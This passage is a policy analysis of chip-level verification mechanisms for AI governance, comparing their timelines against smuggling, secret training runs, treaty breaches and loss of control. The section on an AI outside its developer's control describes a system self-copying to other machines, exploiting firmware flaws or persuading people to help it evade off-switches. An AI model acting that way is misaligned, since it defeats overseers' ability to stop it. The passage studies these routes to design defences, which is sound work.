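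The ratings are based on one author's reading of published work, without a formal survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, the author took the more cautious view, which may explain why flexHEG has the second-lowest rating despite its 2024 demonstration. Secret work by governments or chip companies could also be further along.

According to the paper, governments can require these mechanisms only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips, a period it says will end between about 2032 and 2036. CNAS estimates that research and deployment together take five and a half to eight years, so a programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. In the pessimistic case, where the period ends in about 2032, even the fastest programme would finish only as it ended. These end dates are scenarios, not the output of a model, but they show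 that a delay of a few years could leave governments unable to require the mechanisms at all.

### Four risks compared

| Risk | Mechanism needed | Earliest route | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | Location verification | Software update, 2027 | Chips already smuggled, owners who refuse the update, remote use |
| Secret large training run | A reliable record of large-scale computing | Cloud records and power monitoring, now | Private sites, runs split among providers, smaller runs |
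| Breach of an agreement | Workload checks and protection against tampering | Inspections now, tamper-evident hardware from 2028 | An open breach, until tamper-proof hardware is widespread |
| AI system outside its developer's control | A way to stop chips quickly | The developer's own controls now, firmware licences from the end of 2027 | Copies on chips without licences |

### Chip smuggling

Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. At $25,000 each, that is 40,000 GPUs. A single shipment can contain as many as 10,000 GPUs.

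In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That is partly fair. If China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, it had the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s in early 2026, and 40,000 is less than 3% of that. But those 40,000 were smuggled in only three months, and 40,000 H100s in one cluster could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a week.

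New chips are largely unnecessary here, because a software location check can start in 2027. But a location check doesn't identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese developer rents GPUs in Malaysia, they will pass every location check because they never leave the country.

Congress is trying to deal with remote use separately. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Enforcing them depends on cloud companies and their auditors identifying customers.

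Location checks are useful only while the US wants to restrict China's access to chips, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer. In 2025, he doubted the US would want to for much longer. His doubt seems less justified now, since the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### A secret large training run

How hard it is to hide a training run depends mostly on its size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as one or two NVL72 racks. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier run at more than 100,000 H100s. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and cooling, 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts. Grid operators would notice this,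 and infrared images could show the heat.

A training run that just reaches the EU's compute threshold in 100 days needs about 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts, an ordinary load for a commercial data centre. No one could tell it apart from a climate simulation of the same size by power use alone.

Cloud companies' usage records can help here, especially if the companies also verify their customers' identities. A US executive order had begun to require identity checks on foreign customers before another order revoked it in January 2025. But the records don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can divide a training run among several providers. According to a RAND analysis, BLOOM's training could in theory have been split into 58 parts of 10^22 operations each.

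When a training run is split across sites, the parts have to exchange updates, which used to require very fast connections. Start-ups have since trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training runs.

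Metered chips would help most at private data centres, where no cloud company keeps records. They wouldn't fix a badly written rule, such as one that counts only the computing power used to train the released model. Under that rule, a developer could train a large "teacher" model above the computing threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. Regulators could catch this only if they metered the teacher's training too. Adapting an existing model is even harder to catch, since it typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training.

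Until new chips arrive, other measures can therefore mostly cover frontier-sized training runs, but not runs only a few times larger than the EU's threshold. Even new chips won't fully cover these smaller runs, because developers will be able to carry them out on a few thousand older chips for years.

### Breach of an international agreement

No agreement limits AI training yet, so there is none to violate. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A verbal promise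 about military decisions gives inspectors very little to verify.

Waiting for new chips could delay an agreement as well as leave it unprotected. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates a 15% chance that the US and China will sign an AI treaty involving hardware mechanisms by 2030, rising to about 30% if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029. The author says such figures rely heavily on intuition, but it seems right that the hardware would make a treaty more likely, because governments are reluctant to accept limits when they can't check the other side's compliance. If so, there may be no breach to detect before the hardware arrives because nobody will have signed an agreement. Comparing the argument's two dates misses the harm from that delay.

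If the two governments signed in 2028 anyway, inspections could begin at once, and tamper-evident enclosures might follow by early 2030. Neither would stop a state that expelled the inspectors. Protection against that would have to wait until tamper-proof hardware had replaced the older chips, in the mid-2030s at best.

An open breach could be very large. If China put a tenth of its early-2026 computing power into one cluster, that cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days, so the other side would have weeks to respond.

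### An AI system outside its developer's control

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to lose control of AI systems. People might hand over more and more decisions to them to keep up with competitors, or a developer might accidentally build a system that seeks power on its own. Hardware mechanisms can help only with the accidental case, since people who chose to delegate their decisions would keep renewing the chips' licences.

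Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the accidental version is, or how many chips such a system would use. Warnings are common, though. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. Wang knows the technology well, but he is judging a system that doesn't exist yet.

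A developer that notices the problem in time can cut the power or network connection of its own data centre without any special chip. A system that has copied itself to other people's machines is harder to stop. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the copies could be spread over many small sites.

Weekly licences could stop copies on licensed chips within about a week. If renewing a licence required signatures from five of seven governments, any three could stop the chips by refusing to sign. That would make a fast response possible, but it would also let three governments shut down a rival's data centres on a pretext.

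Firmware may be a better defence against an AI system than against a human owner. An AI system usually can't open a server or drill into a chip, so it would have to find a flaw in the code or persuade someone to help. A tamper-proof casing therefore adds less protection, and correct code matters more. But a system able to escape its developer might well be good at finding flaws, and one flaw could let it bypass the protections on every chip that runs the same code.

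Even if every new data-centre chip had an off-switch, copies of an AI model could run on old chips, consumer hardware and chips from suppliers outside the scheme. New chips can do less about this risk than about the other main risks, however soon they arrive.

### Covering the gap in stages

The most practical reply to the argument is to deploy existing mechanisms and strengthen them later. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* proposes starting with software updates, then adding tamper-evident hardware and finally moving to tamper-proof hardware. Each stage would begin at major data centres and spread from there.

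In the essay's timeline, tamper-evident retrofits reach wide use in 2029–2033 and tamper-proof hardware in 2032–2037. These dates assume a determined effort from early 2026, and the author does not call them likely. Starting in January 2027 would delay both by about a year.

Staging weakens the premise that nothing else covers the gap, but the early stages protect only against weaker attackers. Once a location check is running, legislators may also feel they have dealt with the issue and lose interest in funding the next stage, particularly if they mistake the check for strong protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sensibly suggests using deployable mechanisms in law now and funding research on the others, without passing laws that assume the research has already succeeded.

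### Checks that need no change to the chip

Inspectors can count chips as well as examine them. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres, so a register could track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. If the factories made more AI chips than inspectors count at declared sites, some are missing. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium and plutonium.

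A register of AI chips would have to be very accurate. In early 2026, a register that failed to account for just 1% of the computing power of all AI chips would have left out the equivalent of 150,000 H100s, enough for a frontier training run. Border guards also can't detect chips with a passive sensor, because chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation.

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a register of exported chips. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty. This seems right, because years of missing sales records would be hard to reconstruct once a treaty is signed.

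Inspections can start sooner than any hardware scheme, although the most thorough kind isn't ready. The highest level in one proposed standard for AI audits combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests on sample chips. Its designers say this level isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Simpler visits could still find an undeclared cluster or a broken seal.

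### Buying time with a slowdown

Governments could also delay the risk by slowing AI development. If developers were otherwise going to automate AI research in March 2028, the slowdown would have to last about 10 months to reach the earliest date for a complete retrofit, or nearly three years to reach the latest. It would have to last between two and a half and nearly seven years for chips with built-in mechanisms to become dominant.

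If the slowdown limited training runs rather than chip production, companies could keep replacing their older chips. They would also accumulate a large stock of computing power that they could use if the agreement collapsed.

Any slowdown needs verification from the first day, so verification can't depend on hardware that the slowdown is meant to give people time to build. It would have to begin with inspections, power monitoring and company records, and the parties would have to accept some cheating.

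Political support is uncertain. According to VOA, President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers but say it is unclear what those majorities will do about AI.

### Could AI speed up the new chips?

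AI tools could shorten the design work, a possibility that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions without estimating the effect. If AI halved the one and a half to two years before tape-out, the chips would arrive nine months to a year sooner, but manufacturing them and displacing older chips would still take around four years.

AI systems that can halve the time to design and verify a leading chip may not arrive until about the same time as the systems that worry people. These tools could also help attackers look for flaws, and auditors would have to check circuits that no human designed. AI-assisted design could improve protection in the 2030s, but it can't do much to reduce the risks in 2028.

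### Risks that last beyond 2030

A verification mechanism can still be worth having if it arrives after a risk begins. Smugglers will still want the best chips in 2033, so new chips that closed a gap in smuggling controls in 2032 would come several years late but would still help against later smuggling. Similarly, a treaty signed in 2028 would need enforcing for decades.

This reply fails if the harm is irreversible. A mechanism introduced in 2032 can't undo a loss of control in 2029, and once someone has published a dangerous model's weights, later chips can't be used to delete every copy. For these cases, the early dates in the calendar matter far more than the late ones.

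### Chips made outside US control

Several of these replies are weaker for Chinese-made chips, because a US law can't make Huawei install an update, fit a retrofit or change a design. Even a perfectly phased American programme would leave those chips out.

Huawei is expanding quickly. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of its Ascend 950DT chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The next chip, the 960DT, should go on sale in early 2027, several months ahead of schedule. Its successors in 2028 and 2029 should each have roughly double the computing power of the chip before. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

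These figures don't show Huawei's total output, and the company didn't say how many chips a supernode contains. If each chip were half as fast as an H100, the DeepSeek site alone could reach 10^25 operations in under four days and 10^26 in about five weeks. DeepSeek intends to use the site to run models, but the parties to an agreement would have to consider what else the chips could do.

Chinese chipmakers still face serious production limits. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60% because of component shortages, and leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia. 聯合新聞網's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* (2026) reports that demand in China far exceeds supply, so Huawei can send only small test quantities abroad. Analysts expect Chinese lithography machines, which print the circuits, to need several more years to match the output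 of machines from the Dutch company ASML. For now, foreign buyers who don't want a tracked Nvidia chip can't easily switch to a Chinese one.

Chinese companies could supply more of the world's AI chips in the later years of a wait for new designs. Morgan Stanley forecasts that domestic companies will have 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. If China still accounted for about 10% of the world's new AI computing power, and market share matched share of computing power, Chinese suppliers would provide close to 9% of the world's new capacity. A verification mechanism adopted by every designer except the Chinese ones would not cover that capacity.

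Stricter US rules could speed up China's switch to its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival to develop its own chips. Buyers' fear of being tracked could have the same effect, although China is already trying hard to replace Nvidia for other reasons.

If an agreement included China, Huawei's chips would need verification mechanisms too. Huawei presumably controls the firmware on its own chips, so the Chinese government could order an update about as quickly as the US government could. If Huawei started adding a mechanism to its designs in January 2027, its 2029 chip would be the earliest that could realistically include it. This schedule is much the same as Nvidia's, but it would start only once China agreed.
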